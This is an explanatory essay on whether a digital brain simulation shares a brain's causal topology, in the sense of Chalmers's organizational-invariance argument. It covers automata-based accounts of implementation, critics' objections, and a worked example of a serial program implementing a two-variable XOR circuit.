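# Organizational invariance and whether a digital simulation preserves a brain's causal topology

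## What is being asked about a simulated brain?

A brain simulation is a computer program that calculates, in small time steps, what the cells of a brain would do. Neuroscientists use such programs to test ideas about circuits and diseases. Philosophers also ask whether a machine running a detailed enough simulation would have a mind, with thoughts and experiences of its own, or only a very good description of one.

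The philosopher David Chalmers (2012) gives an influential argument for the first answer in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, which he wrote in 1993. A system's causal topology is the pattern of causal interaction among its parts, whatever the parts are made of. Chalmers argues that systems with the same causal topology have the same mental properties, except those that depend on their surroundings, and that a suitably designed simulation has the causal topology of the brain it models. Some critics reject the claim about minds. Others accept it or take no position on it, but object to the claim about simulations because an ordinary computer changes stored numbers by passing them through a shared processor, which looks like a very different causal pattern from a brain's.

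### How a computer simulates a neuron

A neuron is a cell that sends brief electrical pulses, or spikes, to other cells across junctions called synapses. Between spikes, incoming signals raise or lower the voltage across the neuron's membrane. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike.

The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, one of the simplest models in use, reduces all this to a stored voltage and a rule for changing it. *Integrate-And-Fire Models*, a section of the textbook Neuronal Dynamics, derives the rule from elementary circuit theory. The membrane stores charge, like a capacitor C, and lets some of it leak away, as if through a resistor R. If v is the voltage above its resting level, an incoming current I therefore splits into v/R, which leaks out, and C dv/dt, which charges the membrane. Multiplying through by R and writing τ for RC gives τ dv/dt = −v + RI. The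 −v term is the leak, which pulls the voltage back towards rest. RI is the value v would settle at under a steady current, and τ, the time constant, sets how quickly it gets there.

The equation describes smooth change. A digital computer has to move in jumps, so the program picks a short time step dt and applies the rule once per step:

v′ = v + dt(−v + RI)/τ

If v = 10 mV, RI = 20 mV, τ = 20 ms and dt = 0.1 ms, the term in brackets is 10 mV. Dividing it by 20 ms gives a rate of 0.5 mV per millisecond, which adds 0.05 mV in 0.1 ms, so the new voltage is 10.05 mV. The exact solution is 10.0499 mV, so the step introduces very little error. The program overwrites 10 with 10.05 and repeats the calculation. With a threshold of 15 mV and constant input, the neuron fires after 139 steps, or about 14 ms of simulated time. The program then resets the voltage and changes the input of every neuron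 downstream.

A whole-brain model consists of many copies of this rule and a table of connections. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built one for the fruit fly, with 127,400 neurons and a wiring table derived from electron microscopy. In their model, a spike takes effect after 1.8 ms, adding 0.275 mV per synapse to the receiving neuron's input term, or subtracting as much if the sending neuron is inhibitory. The effect then fades over a few milliseconds. The largest neuron-level simulations have now reached the size of a human brain. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, ran 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons with 100 trillion synapses on a Chinese supercomputer. They drew the individual connections at random, within statistics from brain scans, so the model does not map any particular person's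 brain. It also does not learn, because the connections stayed fixed during the run.

### The machine underneath

A computer's memory is a long row of numbered cells, and each cell's number is its address. Each cell stores a pattern of zeros and ones physically, for example as the presence or absence of small electric charges. A simulated neuron's voltage is stored at an address and doesn't change until the machine writes a new value there.

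The processor does the arithmetic. It has a few registers, which are small, very fast stores for the numbers in immediate use. To update one neuron, the processor copies the voltage from memory into a register, applies the rule and writes the result back. Then it does the same for the next neuron, using the same circuits. A supercomputer divides the work among many processors, but each one still usually handles many neurons. The run by Feng and colleagues used 11.2 million processor cores, with an average of about 7,700 neurons per core.

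A clock, an electrical signal that rises and falls at a fixed rate, typically billions of times a second, keeps the circuits in step. Registers take on new contents only when the clock ticks. Clock cycles are separate from simulated time steps. An update step, one complete pass in which every simulated part moves forward by dt, takes many clock cycles, and its length in real time depends on the machine. Shiu and colleagues needed about five minutes of computing on a single processor thread to advance their simulated fly by one second.

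The program is the list of instructions that the processor carries out, such as copying a number, adding two numbers, or going to another part of the list if a simulated neuron's voltage has passed its threshold. In a stored-program computer, the usual kind, the instructions are in memory with the data, so loading a different program can turn a brain simulator into a word processor without rewiring. Chalmers holds that this programmability distinguishes a computer from a device that merely carries out some computation. He also distinguishes the program from the machine that runs it. The program is a string of symbols and causes nothing by itself, but the dispute over simulated brains is about the running machine, in which real voltages cause other voltages.

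### Simulating, implementing, duplicating

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, define "simulate" and "implement" separately, though the words are often used as synonyms. A small circuit from their paper helps show the difference. It has two parts, x and y, and an input u, each of which is 0 or 1. At every step, the next x is the current y, and the next y is x XOR u, which is 1 if x and u differ and 0 if they agree. For example, if x = 0, y = 1 and u = 0, the circuit goes to x = 1, y = 0.

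Simulation is the loosest relation. One system simulates another when people use its states to represent the other's. By this definition, a film of the circuit during a single run counts as a simulation of that run when it is played back, because it shows the right values in the right order. The film counts even though it works nothing like the circuit.

An intervention, which sets one variable to a chosen value from outside, exposes the difference by showing what else changes. Forcing y to 0 in the circuit, in the state above, makes the next x 0 instead of 1. Painting a 0 over the y in one frame of the film leaves the next frame unchanged. In the circuit, the next x depends counterfactually on the present y, since it would have been different had y been different. (The next y depends on x and u, not on the present y.) No frame of the film depends counterfactually on the frame before it.

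Implementation requires these dependences. According to Chalmers, a physical system implements a computation when the system's causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. The match must hold for every state and input the rules cover, including those that don't occur in a given run. Unlike the film, two electronic registers implement the circuit's rule when a mechanism sets each register's next value as the rule prescribes.

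Duplication is stricter than implementation because it also requires the same physical make-up at the level in question. If the original circuit consists of electrical relays, a second set of relays duplicates it, while a silicon version implements the same rule without duplicating the relays. The observation that a simulated storm gets nothing wet shows that a simulation need not be a duplicate. It may still be an implementation, and Kanai and Ma stress that calling something a simulation does not settle whether it is one.

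Brain modellers also routinely intervene on their models. Shiu and colleagues switched on sugar-sensing neurons in their model, then silenced the 200 most responsive neurons one at a time to see which were needed for the feeding response. In another test, they activated 106 types of neuron in the model and found that 11 drove a motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis, its feeding tube. When they activated the same types with light in living flies, 10 of the 11 produced the movement. Across the 164 predictions they could check, 91% matched the results in the animal. The figure is 84% without the 106-type test, in which most cell types do nothing and a correct "no" is easy to get. This is good evidence that interventions on the model have effects similar to those in the fly. It leaves open how the computer's own parts are causally related, because silencing a neuron in the model means changing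 how the program handles some stored numbers.

### What functionalism claims

Functionalism is the view that what makes something a particular mental state is its causal role, meaning what causes it and how it affects other states and behaviour. Pain, on this view, is roughly whatever state injury causes and which then causes wincing, avoidance and the wish for it to stop. This description doesn't mention neurons, so a creature with a different chemistry could be in pain too. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) discusses a more specific version, computational functionalism, on which a system's computational organization determines whether it is conscious.

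Functionalism is easier to accept for some mental properties than for others. Learning and perception are largely things a mind does, so it seems fair to describe them by their causal roles. A phenomenal property is what an experience is like for the one who has it, such as the taste of chocolate or the feeling of a scraped knee. Many philosophers doubt that any description of causes and effects could define a feeling. Chalmers shares this doubt, but he claims that two systems with the same fine-grained causal organization nevertheless have the same experiences. One can therefore reject functionalism as a definition of consciousness and still think that the right organization would always bring consciousness with it.

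### Three questions

Arguments about simulated brains tend to run together three questions that have different subjects and call for different evidence.

1. Does mind depend only on causal organization?
2. Does the simulating computer have the brain's causal organization?
3. Is the organization that the computer has the one that matters?

The question of whether mind depends only on causal organization would arise even if nobody had ever built a computer. Someone who thinks that consciousness needs living cells, or some particular physical field, would answer no. Answering no does not by itself rule out conscious computers, because, as Campero and colleagues point out, one can reject computational functionalism and still accept that digital machines could be conscious, provided their hardware meets some further, non-computational condition.

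Whether the computer has the brain's organization depends on how the machine's physical parts depend on one another, and on what one requires before calling two patterns of dependence the same. A functionalist can consistently be sceptical about simulation. Imagine a billion small electronic devices, each doing the job of one neuron, with wires between them wherever the brain has connections. A functionalist may grant that this network has the organization of the brain it replaces, and so has its mind. The same person may look at an ordinary computer and find no device for each neuron and no wire for each connection, only numbers in memory and a processor that works through them in turn. If mind depends on how the parts of a system act on each other, as functionalism holds, then on this person's view the computer has the wrong parts acting in the wrong pattern, however well its numbers track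 the brain. Campero and colleagues mention another reason a functionalist might be sceptical: they may hold that the relevant computation is analog, meaning that it uses continuously varying quantities, and so cannot be carried out by digital machines.

Defenders of simulation answer that the dependences are all present, though indirectly. If the number for one neuron had been different, the processor would have written a different number for its neighbour. CerebroSim is an example of how indirect this can get. To save memory, its designers devised a scheme that stores no individual synapses. Each time a neuron fires, the program regenerates that neuron's connections from a seed number, with the same targets, strengths and delays as before. This is a serious departure from the brain for someone who thinks that a brain's organization includes standing connections between lasting parts, but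 it makes no difference to someone who requires only that the right spikes have the right effects.

Even if the computer shares some organization with the brain, it may be the wrong organization, because both systems are organized at many levels. A brain has patterns of interaction among molecules, among neurons and among whole regions, and Chalmers thinks the relevant level is probably that of neurons or higher. The fly model leaves out the shapes of neurons, the direct electrical contacts between them and the slower chemical signals that alter how whole circuits respond, so a computer that implemented it perfectly would reproduce only part of the fly's organization. Dueweke's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes a more detailed simulation, a mouse cortex of almost ten million neurons, but added detail helps only if the mind depends on it. The computer also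 implements several computations at once. Chalmers's desktop machine was running a text editor and a clock program as he wrote. A machine that implements a network of neurons also has the organization of a processor and its memory, and theories of consciousness differ over whether both kinds of organization can count.

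## What is a causal topology, and when do two systems share one?

For Chalmers, a computer has the same organization as a brain only if the two share a causal topology, a pattern of causal links between parts that leaves out what the parts are made of and how the links work. He compares it to the topology of a network. An underground map, for example, shows which stations a line connects but leaves out distances, tunnels and trains. A causal topology omits similar details but also covers change over time, because it includes how each part's state affects what the other parts do next.

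Two systems can share a topology at one level of detail and differ at another. For questions about the mind, Chalmers chooses a level fine enough to determine how behaviour comes about.

### Properties that survive a change of material

Chalmers lists five kinds of change that preserve a system's causal topology:

- moving the system somewhere else
- stretching, shrinking or distorting it
- replacing sufficiently small parts with others that do the same local job, such as a neuron with a silicon chip that has the same inputs and outputs
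- replacing the links between parts with others that carry the same dependences, such as a mechanical link in a telephone exchange with an electrical one
- any other change that leaves the pattern of interaction as it was

The words "sufficiently small" matter in the third item because a replacement for a whole brain could have the right inputs and outputs but work quite differently inside, for instance by looking up every response in an enormous table. Replacing one neuron at a time rules this out, because all the interactions among the neurons have to stay.

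The last item is a catch-all, and the dispute about computers falls under it. None of the other four changes turns a network of parts that act in parallel into a machine that stores their states in memory and updates them through one processor. We need a more precise definition of the pattern to settle whether that change preserves it.

An organizational invariant is a property that a system keeps through every change that preserves its causal topology. Most properties are not organizational invariants. An aeroplane can keep its causal topology when it lands, but it is no longer flying. If someone gradually replaced the parts of a digestive system with pieces of metal that interacted in the same pattern, it would eventually stop breaking down food and extracting energy, so it would no longer be digesting. A tube of toothpaste could become a sphere full of peanut butter with the same causal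 topology, but it would no longer be a tube of toothpaste. Flying depends on height, digestion on chemistry, and being a tube of toothpaste on shape and contents, none of which are part of a causal topology.

Chalmers applies the same test to simulated storms. A hurricane needs wind and air, so being a hurricane is not an organizational invariant either. He claims that mental properties are organizational invariants, except those that depend partly on the environment. For example, a person who knows that it is raining stops knowing it if the rain stops, even if nothing in the brain changes. But he holds that the brain's contribution to such knowledge is still an organizational invariant.

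Harnad (2012), in *The Causal Topography of Cognition*, rejects the contrast and argues that a computer can simulate the causal structure of cognition but cannot implement it, just as it can simulate a furnace without heating a house. The furnace example shows that some causal powers do not carry over to a simulation. Chalmers can accept this, because heating, like digestion, depends on particular physical features. The example counts against him only if thinking and feeling also depend on such features, which is the point in dispute.

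### Writing the pattern down

Chalmers makes the notion exact using automata, which are abstract machines defined by their states and rules. The simplest kind he considers, a finite-state automaton (FSA), has a finite set of internal states, a set of inputs and a set of outputs. For every state S and input I, a rule (S, I) → (S′, O′) gives the next state S′ and the output O′.

A physical system implements a finite-state automaton (FSA) if its physical states, inputs and outputs can be mapped to the formal ones in a way that satisfies every rule of the FSA. For a rule that takes state S and input I to state S′ and output O′, being in a physical state that maps to S and receiving an input that maps to I must reliably cause the system to enter a state that maps to S′ and produce an output that maps to O′. Many different physical states can map to the same S. For example, slightly different voltages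 in a memory cell can all count as 1.

If organization means interaction among parts, an FSA leaves out most of it, because its states are labels with no internal structure. The two-variable circuit, in which the next x is the present y and the next y is x XOR u, has four possible states, labelled A (x = 0, y = 0), B (0, 1), C (1, 0) and D (1, 1). A motor that turns a four-position rotary switch to the right position for each input implements the resulting FSA. But the switch has only one moving part, and nothing in it corresponds to x or to y.

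A combinatorial-state automaton (CSA) puts the parts back. Its state is a list of components [S¹, S², …, Sⁿ], each with a finite number of possible values. For each component, a rule gives the next value from the whole present list and the input. To implement a CSA, a physical system must divide into components as well, with a mapping from the states of each physical component to the values of the matching formal one. The causal condition is the same as before, except that it now covers every combination of component values. The two-variable circuit is a CSA with two components, one input and no separate output:

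| u | x | y | next x | next y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

While u stays at 0, the two parts swap values at every step. While u stays at 1, the circuit cycles through the four states 00, 01, 11 and 10, in that order. Any system that implements the table does the same, whether it consists of relays, transistors or people passing notes, so the ability to count to four in this way is a simple organizational invariant.

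Excluding the rotary switch requires one more condition. Suppose someone defines "x = 1" as "the switch is at C or D" and "y = 1" as "the switch is at B or D". The switch then satisfies every row of the table, although x and y are only two ways of grouping the positions of a single part. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, shows that unless the components are independent in some strong sense, any system that implements the corresponding FSA also implements the CSA. He therefore requires each component to correspond to a distinct physical region of the system, which excludes the switch but allows two separate relays.

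A simulated neuron whose voltage has its own address in memory also seems to pass. Connections that never change need no regions of their own, because they belong to the rules of the CSA and not to its state. CerebroSim, the human-scale simulation, therefore does not fail the test just because it regenerates a neuron's connections each time the neuron fires. In a brain that learns, however, the strength of a connection changes with experience, so it would be part of the state, and the distinct-region condition would require a physical region to hold it.

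These conditions are very demanding for a large CSA. Chalmers considers one with 1,000 components, each of which can take ten values. It has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, and the rules specify one of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ candidate successors for each. He calculates that the chance of an arbitrary set of physical states satisfying all the rules is less than one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ raised to the power 10¹⁰⁰⁰, a number with 10¹⁰⁰³ zeros. By the same calculation, the two-variable circuit has eight rules with four candidates each, so the chance is one in 4⁸, or 65,536.

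Chalmers offers the calculation against Putnam and Searle, who argue that almost any object implements almost any computation under a suitable interpretation. The calculation assumes that nobody chooses the mapping afterwards to make it fit. It has limited relevance to simulated brains, because programmers set up the machine to follow the brain's rules, so it does not follow them by chance.

### From invariance to computational sufficiency

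With CSAs in hand, Chalmers can argue for what he calls computational sufficiency, the thesis that the right kind of computation is enough for a mind. Leaving aside what the environment contributes, the argument runs as follows:

1. Mental properties are organizational invariants, so systems with the same fine-grained causal topology have the same mental properties.
2. A CSA can specify the brain's causal topology, with a component for each part and rules for the interactions among them.
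3. Any system that implements this CSA shares the brain's causal topology.
4. Therefore any system that implements this CSA has the brain's mental properties.

Chalmers requires the same internal organization, not just the same behaviour, because he thinks a giant lookup table might behave exactly like a person and have no mind.

The philosophers David Armstrong and David Lewis define learning, perception and some other properties by their causal roles. For these properties the first premise follows directly, because systems with the same topology have states in the same roles. For conscious experience, Chalmers relies instead on thought experiments about gradually replacing neurons with chips.

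The second premise requires each part to have only a finite number of states that affect the other parts. Chalmers thinks this is likely because a noisy biological system cannot depend on infinitely precise quantities.

Egan (2012), in *Metaphysics and Computational Cognitive Science*, agrees that the human mind is probably a very complex CSA, but she points out that working models of the mind rarely take this form. For example, a model may explain how a person grasps an object by describing the brain as subtracting the hand's position vector from the target's. Such a model specifies a mathematical function and may leave the parts that compute it unspecified. Redescribing it as a CSA can add structure that the original mechanism does not have. Egan also insists that one must identify a system's physical causal structure independently of the computation it is supposed to implement. For a brain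 simulation, this means that calling a program variable "neuron 4,071" does not make anything in the machine a counterpart of that neuron. Any counterpart must lie in how the machine's physical states depend on one another.

The third premise matters most for the question about computers. Chalmers supports it by claiming that a CSA is "a perfect formalization" of causal topology, because it specifies a division into parts, the possible states of each part and the way these states interact. If he is right, two systems that implement the same CSA must have the same topology at that level, but they could differ if the pattern of interaction includes anything that a CSA omits.

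In a note added in 2011, Chalmers says that the right computation guarantees a mind as a matter of natural law, not logic. He allows that in a world with different laws, a system could have had a brain's organization and no experiences.

The conclusion of the four steps applies to whatever implements the brain's CSA, which a simulation might or might not do. Chalmers adds that a simulation will share the causal topology of the system it models "if appropriately designed". He does not spell out the design, but some programs clearly fall short. The two-variable circuit returns to its starting state every four steps while u stays at 1. To find the circuit's state after 1,000,001 steps, a program can divide by four, get a remainder of one and compute a single step. Starting from 00, it will correctly output 01. The program predicts the circuit's behaviour without ever having states that stand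 in for the other million steps. A brain simulation that used similar shortcuts would be useful for prediction, but it would give no reason to think that the computer had the brain's organization.

### What a CSA leaves open

The table for the two-variable circuit also shows which variables each next value depends on. In any two rows that differ only in x, the next x is the same, so the next x does not depend on the present x. Comparing rows this way for every variable shows that the next x depends only on y, and the next y depends only on x and u. In his 1996 paper, Chalmers allows for an implementation condition in these local terms. Where a component depends on only a few others, the right values of those few must be enough to cause its next value. This suits a brain, in which a neuron receives signals directly from a small fraction of the other neurons.

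All these dependences run from one complete state to the next. The table does not specify how the influence gets from y to x. A wire could carry it, or a clerk could read y from one card and write the same value on another. If the clerk is as reliable as the wire, both arrangements satisfy the condition.

Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, describes how much is lost in this way. His main example is the Turing machine, an idealized computer whose head moves along a tape one square at a time, reading and writing symbols. Chalmers redescribes it as a CSA by putting the state of the head and the contents of every square into one list. This description no longer distinguishes the data from the mechanism that operates on them. It also loses the need to move past the squares in between to reach a distant one, because a CSA's rules allow any component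 to affect any other in a single step. Finally, it omits which operations are basic and which can happen at the same time.

Sprevak therefore objects that CSAs are not general enough to capture what it takes to implement every kind of computation. The same omissions make CSAs convenient for defenders of simulated minds. Since the formalism does not distinguish a processor from the data it works on, it gives no reason to treat an influence that passes through a processor differently from one that passes along a wire.

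Miłkowski (2011), in *Beyond Formal Structure*, thinks a theory of implementation should include such differences. He imagines a Linux laptop running an old word processor on an emulator, a program that imitates an old Macintosh. The emulator can break down, but a real Macintosh has no emulator and so cannot fail in this way. He also points out that a serial system and a parallel one may take different amounts of time to compute the same function, and that psychologists use reaction times to work out which kind of process the brain uses.

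Brains and simulations also differ in how faults spread. A faulty adding circuit in a processor can disturb every simulated neuron that the processor updates, including neurons with no connection to one another. Damage to a single neuron in a brain affects others through its connections. A lack of oxygen can harm all of a brain's neurons at once, but neurons do not signal one another through the oxygen supply, whereas every influence between simulated neurons passes through the processor. A defender of CSAs can reply that a faulty computer no longer implements the CSA, so its behaviour is irrelevant to what the working machine implements. That reply is fair if the CSA captures all of the relevant organization, but it does not help to show that the CSA does so.

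A more technical problem is that a machine can break the table's rules between steps. Suppose that x = 0, y = 1 and u = 0. According to the table, the circuit should go to x = 1, y = 0. A machine that updates one variable at a time might save a copy of the old x, write the new x and then use the copy to work out the new y. After the first write, its memory holds x = 1, y = 1. The table says that this state should lead to itself when u = 0, but the machine goes on to x = 1, y = 0. It therefore follows the table only if its state is checked at the end of each complete update step, rather than after every write.

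One can solve this by counting the contents of the two memory cells as the values of x and y only when the processor is at the start of an update step. But then whether the first cell currently represents x depends partly on a register elsewhere in the machine, which stores the processor's place in the program. This is hard to reconcile with the requirement that each component have its own region.

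In 1996 Chalmers recognized a similar difficulty with virtual memory, in which a computer moves data around and uses a pointer, a stored address, to find them again. He conceded that the distinct-region condition may be too strong, because a value that moves about has no fixed region of its own. He suggested either a more flexible requirement of independence or a two-stage definition. In the first stage, a computer implements a large CSA in the strict sense, with components for its memory cells, its registers and its place in the program. In the second, a mathematical relation connects the large CSA to the smaller one of interest. Under this definition, a serial computer could implement the two-variable circuit if the relation between the two automata is of the right kind, but Chalmers did not say which relations qualify.

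Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define such relations more exactly. They treat both the physical system and the computation as causal models, which are sets of variables with rules for how each depends on others. The computation is an abstraction of the system if interventions on the two match. Changing the system, letting it run and translating the result must give the same answer as translating the change, making it in the computation and running that. In one of their examples, a neural network with 13 variables matches a logic circuit with seven. Pairs of the network's units stand for single variables of the circuit, and a layer of four units has no counterpart.

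If an abstraction may skip variables in this way, it may also skip the contents of a serial computer's memory partway through an update step. Setting the x cell to a new value at the start of a step has the same effect on later steps as setting x in the circuit, so the serial machine would qualify. The answer still depends on which translations between variables are acceptable. Geiger and colleagues show that one can also describe a single system using a different set of variables, so that setting one new variable corresponds to a complicated change to several old ones. They warn that loose standards for translations may allow too many claims about what a system computes and represents.

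Miłkowski suggests a different formalism, abstract state machines, which can describe an algorithm at several levels of detail. Chalmers takes up this idea in *The Varieties of Computation* (2012), his reply to Miłkowski and other commentators. But Miłkowski thinks no change of formalism will be enough, because timing and breakdowns depend on how the physical machine is built.

Chalmers's original paper uses John Searle's Chinese room to address serial updating. In Searle's thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. Chalmers imagines that the person is simulating a brain, with a slip of paper for each neuron, and argues that one could reach this arrangement from a real brain by small steps. Little demons first replace the neurons one by one, each doing the same causal work as the neuron it replaces. Then one demon takes over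 the work of two neighbours, and so on, until a single demon keeps track of every neuron by making marks on paper. Chalmers calls the result baroque but holds that the brain's causal organization is still there among the marks, and that the demon is only "a kind of causal facilitator".

Merging two demons into one is not among the first four changes on Chalmers's list. Before the merger, each demon's action affects its neighbour. Afterwards, the marks affect one another only through the one demon that handles both. The pattern stays the same if only the marks count as parts, as the CSA condition allows, because every row of the table still holds. If the demon also counts as a part, the pattern changes from a network of neighbours to a hub connected to everything else.

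## What causes what inside a computer that runs a simulation?

In an ordinary computer, the processor plays the same role as Chalmers's single demon, because no stored value changes without it. The two-variable circuit is small enough to show exactly how this affects a causal pattern. Kanai and Ma describe an electronic version in which an "update mechanism" writes the next x and the next y into two registers, but they do not specify how the mechanism works. A short program on an ordinary processor can serve as this mechanism. The program, the trace and the interventions below are an original worked example, not findings from the literature.

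### One update step, instruction by instruction

*Information and Computation* describes the ordinary computer as doing "one single thing at a time". In each cycle, the processor reads one instruction from memory and carries it out. A small store called the program counter holds the address of the next instruction.

The processor in *computer simulation of a computer* has a single register and is about as simple as a usable one can be. LOAD copies a memory cell into the register, and STORE copies the register into a memory cell. ADD and AND combine the register with a memory cell and leave the result in the register. BNZ ("branch if nonzero") sets the program counter to a chosen address if the register isn't zero, so a program can go back to its beginning. Each instruction has a three-digit binary code, such as 100 for AND. The example also needs an XOR instruction, whose code is assumed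 here to be 101.

The memory cells X, Y and U hold the circuit's x, y and u, and the circuit starts from x = 1, y = 0, u = 1. The next x is the present y, which is 0. The next y is x XOR u, or 1 XOR 1, which is also 0. The circuit therefore goes to (x, y) = (0, 0).

A naive program applies the two rules in order: LOAD Y, STORE X, LOAD X, XOR U, STORE Y. The first two instructions put 0 into X. The third should load the old x, but the second has overwritten it, so the program computes 0 XOR 1 and ends at (0, 1).

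This program has the wrong causal structure and can give the wrong answer. It overwrites the old x before reading it, so x affects nothing, and the next y depends on the present y instead. While u stays at 1, the program flips between two states, whereas the circuit cycles through four. The program's next state is still correct whenever x and y are equal, which is the case in half of the possible states. Computing y first also fails. From (1, 0) it correctly gives (0, 0), but on the next step it gives (1, 1) instead of (0, 1).

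The usual repair is to save the old x in a temporary cell, T. The complete program has nine instructions, and the last two send the processor back to the start by loading a constant 1 and branching:

| Address | Instruction | Register | T | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | (start of step) | any | any | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | LOAD X | 1 | any | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | STORE T | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | LOAD Y | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
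| 3 | STORE X | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | LOAD T | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | XOR U | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | STORE Y | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | LOAD the constant 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | BNZ 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Memory already holds the right answer after instruction 3, before the processor has computed y. While u stays at 1, the circuit changes only one variable at each step, so X and Y never hold a pair of values out of sequence. When u is 0 they do, for example when the memory cells pass through (1, 1) on the way from (0, 1) to (1, 0).

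Wyrd Smythe, a retired programmer who has blogged about Chalmers's paper, calls such pairs "illegal transitory states". In *Failed States (part 2)* (2019), he points out that a program stepping through the states of a whole brain would produce many billions of them. But all digital hardware has in-between states. *Intermediate States* (2019), from the same blog, explains that signals inside a digital circuit need time to settle, and that the machine works only because it doesn't read them until the clock ticks.

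An electronic version of the two-variable circuit, with two registers and an XOR gate, also has unsettled signals. But its registers never hold an out-of-sequence pair of values, because both update at the same clock tick. The program's memory cells can hold such a pair for several ticks, so it can be observed even if we check the computer's state only at each tick.

### Two causal graphs

A causal graph has a point for each variable and an arrow from one variable to another wherever setting the first can directly change the second. The circuit's graph has three arrows, from y to x, from x to y, and from u to y. Each arrow runs from one step to the next.

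In the machine, the arrow from y to x becomes a chain from cell Y through the register to cell X. The arrow from x to y becomes a longer chain, from X through the register to T, then through the register again, where U also has an effect, and on to Y. Both chains use the same register at different times.

Every link in these chains has further causes. When instruction 3 writes a value into X, the outcome depends on:

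- the program counter, because if it had contained 6, the value would have gone into Y
- the instruction at address 3, because a LOAD there would have left X unchanged
- the processor's circuits, which carry the instruction out
- the clock, without which nothing would have moved.

These four have arrows to every change of a stored value. The circuit's graph has nothing similar, although any electronic version of the circuit would also need a clock or another way to synchronize its parts. Kanai and Ma's description of a digital machine's physical state also includes registers, memory, clocks, data lines and the power supply's state, so a complete graph would be even larger.

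In this small program, x and y don't affect the program counter, because the register always contains a 1 at the final branch. But a program that simulates neurons typically branches when a voltage passes the threshold, so the simulated neuron's voltage affects the program counter and, through it, what the processor does next.

The machine's graph still contains the circuit's graph. We can find it by leaving the program and the clock unchanged, looking at memory only when the program counter is at 0, and tracing what the next values of X and Y depend on. These dependencies give the same three arrows. The register and T don't appear because the program overwrites both before using them, so their contents at the start of a step make no difference.

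### Intervening on the machine

Both the circuit and the undisturbed machine go from (1, 0) to (0, 0) when u is 1. The table gives the results of disturbing them.

| Intervention | Circuit goes to | Machine goes to |
|---|---|---|
| Set y to 1 before the step | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Set x to 0 before the step | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Set X to 0 just after instruction 1 | no counterpart | (0, 0) |
| Set T to 0 just after instruction 1 | no counterpart | (0, 1) |
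| Set X to 1 just after instruction 3 | no counterpart | (1, 0) |
| Change the stored XOR to AND before the step | no counterpart | (0, 1), with a different rule from then on |
| Stop the clock before the step | no counterpart | stays at (1, 0) |

The first two interventions have the same effect on both systems. Any other way of setting x, y and u between steps also has the same effect on both, because the program gives the same result as the circuit for all eight combinations of values.

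A physical cell's role changes during a step. At the start, X holds the present x. Once the processor has copied it, changing X makes no difference, because the program is about to overwrite it. Changing T then has the same effect as changing x would have had before the step. After instruction 3, X holds the next x, but Y still holds the present y. The circuit is never in a state where x has a copy elsewhere but no new value yet.

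Changing the instruction, unlike changing a variable, changes the rule that the variables follow. With the codes above, flipping one binary digit turns XOR (101) into AND (100). While u is 1, the variables then swap values at every step, and the machine no longer counts to four. Holding u at 0 in the circuit would also make x and y swap, but the circuit would still be following its old rule, and it would count to four again once u returned to 1. Changing the circuit's rule would require replacing the XOR gate with an AND gate, which would make it a different circuit. In the stored-program machine, changing the rule only requires writing to a different memory cell from the ones that hold the variables.

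### What the machine keeps, adds and loses

As long as the program stays the same, the clock keeps running and the hardware works, the machine exactly preserves how the circuit's state at the start of each update step depends on its state at the start of the previous one. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) also describe a basic stored-program computer that simulates another small system with full functional equivalence, but they deny that the computer would have the same experience as that system.

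The machine adds intermediaries (the register and T) and shared conditions, such as the program and the clock. T is optional, because a program can swap the contents of two cells without a temporary copy by combining them with XOR three times. But X then briefly contains x XOR y, which is neither its old value nor its new one.

The machine does not reproduce simultaneous changes. The circuit's x and y take on their new values together, but the program writes X three instructions before Y. Packing x and y into a single memory cell would let one STORE change both, but no processor can write billions of voltages at once.

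There may also be no single part of the machine that plays the role of a given variable throughout. The nine-instruction program stores x and y in the same two cells at every step, but many simulations read the present values from one block of memory, write the next values into a second block and then swap the blocks' roles. This avoids the overwriting error without a temporary copy, but it makes x alternate between two addresses. To hold y at 0 for a long time, an experimenter would have to set two cells in turn instead of one.

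Kanai and Ma consider an extreme case in which every time step has its own pair of parts and nothing is ever overwritten. For any run up to a chosen length, this system gives the same outputs as the circuit. But no lasting part corresponds to y, so holding y constant would mean intervening on a whole series of parts. They conclude that the system's internal structure differs from that of the version with two registers.

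Caches cause a similar problem on a smaller scale. A cache is a fast store where a processor keeps copies of recently used memory cells. While the processor works on a copy, the original cell may be out of date, and changing it may have no effect. So where an experimenter would have to intervene to change y depends on what the processor has done recently.

### How large simulators schedule their updates

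A simulator of a large neural network must also keep the neurons it has already updated from affecting those it has not yet updated. Simulators can do this by using the delay between a spike and its effect. *Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck* (2021) describes a repeating cycle in which the program updates all the neurons, then exchanges the latest spikes among its processes (separately running parts of the simulation), and finally delivers each spike to its targets.

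Each neuron has a ring buffer, a short circular list with one slot for each upcoming time step. When a spike arrives, the program adds the connection's strength to the slot for the step when the spike should take effect. With steps of 0.1 ms and the fly model's 1.8 ms delay, that would be 18 slots ahead. At that step, the program uses the slot's total to update the receiving neuron. The order in which the program updates neurons within a step therefore doesn't affect the result.

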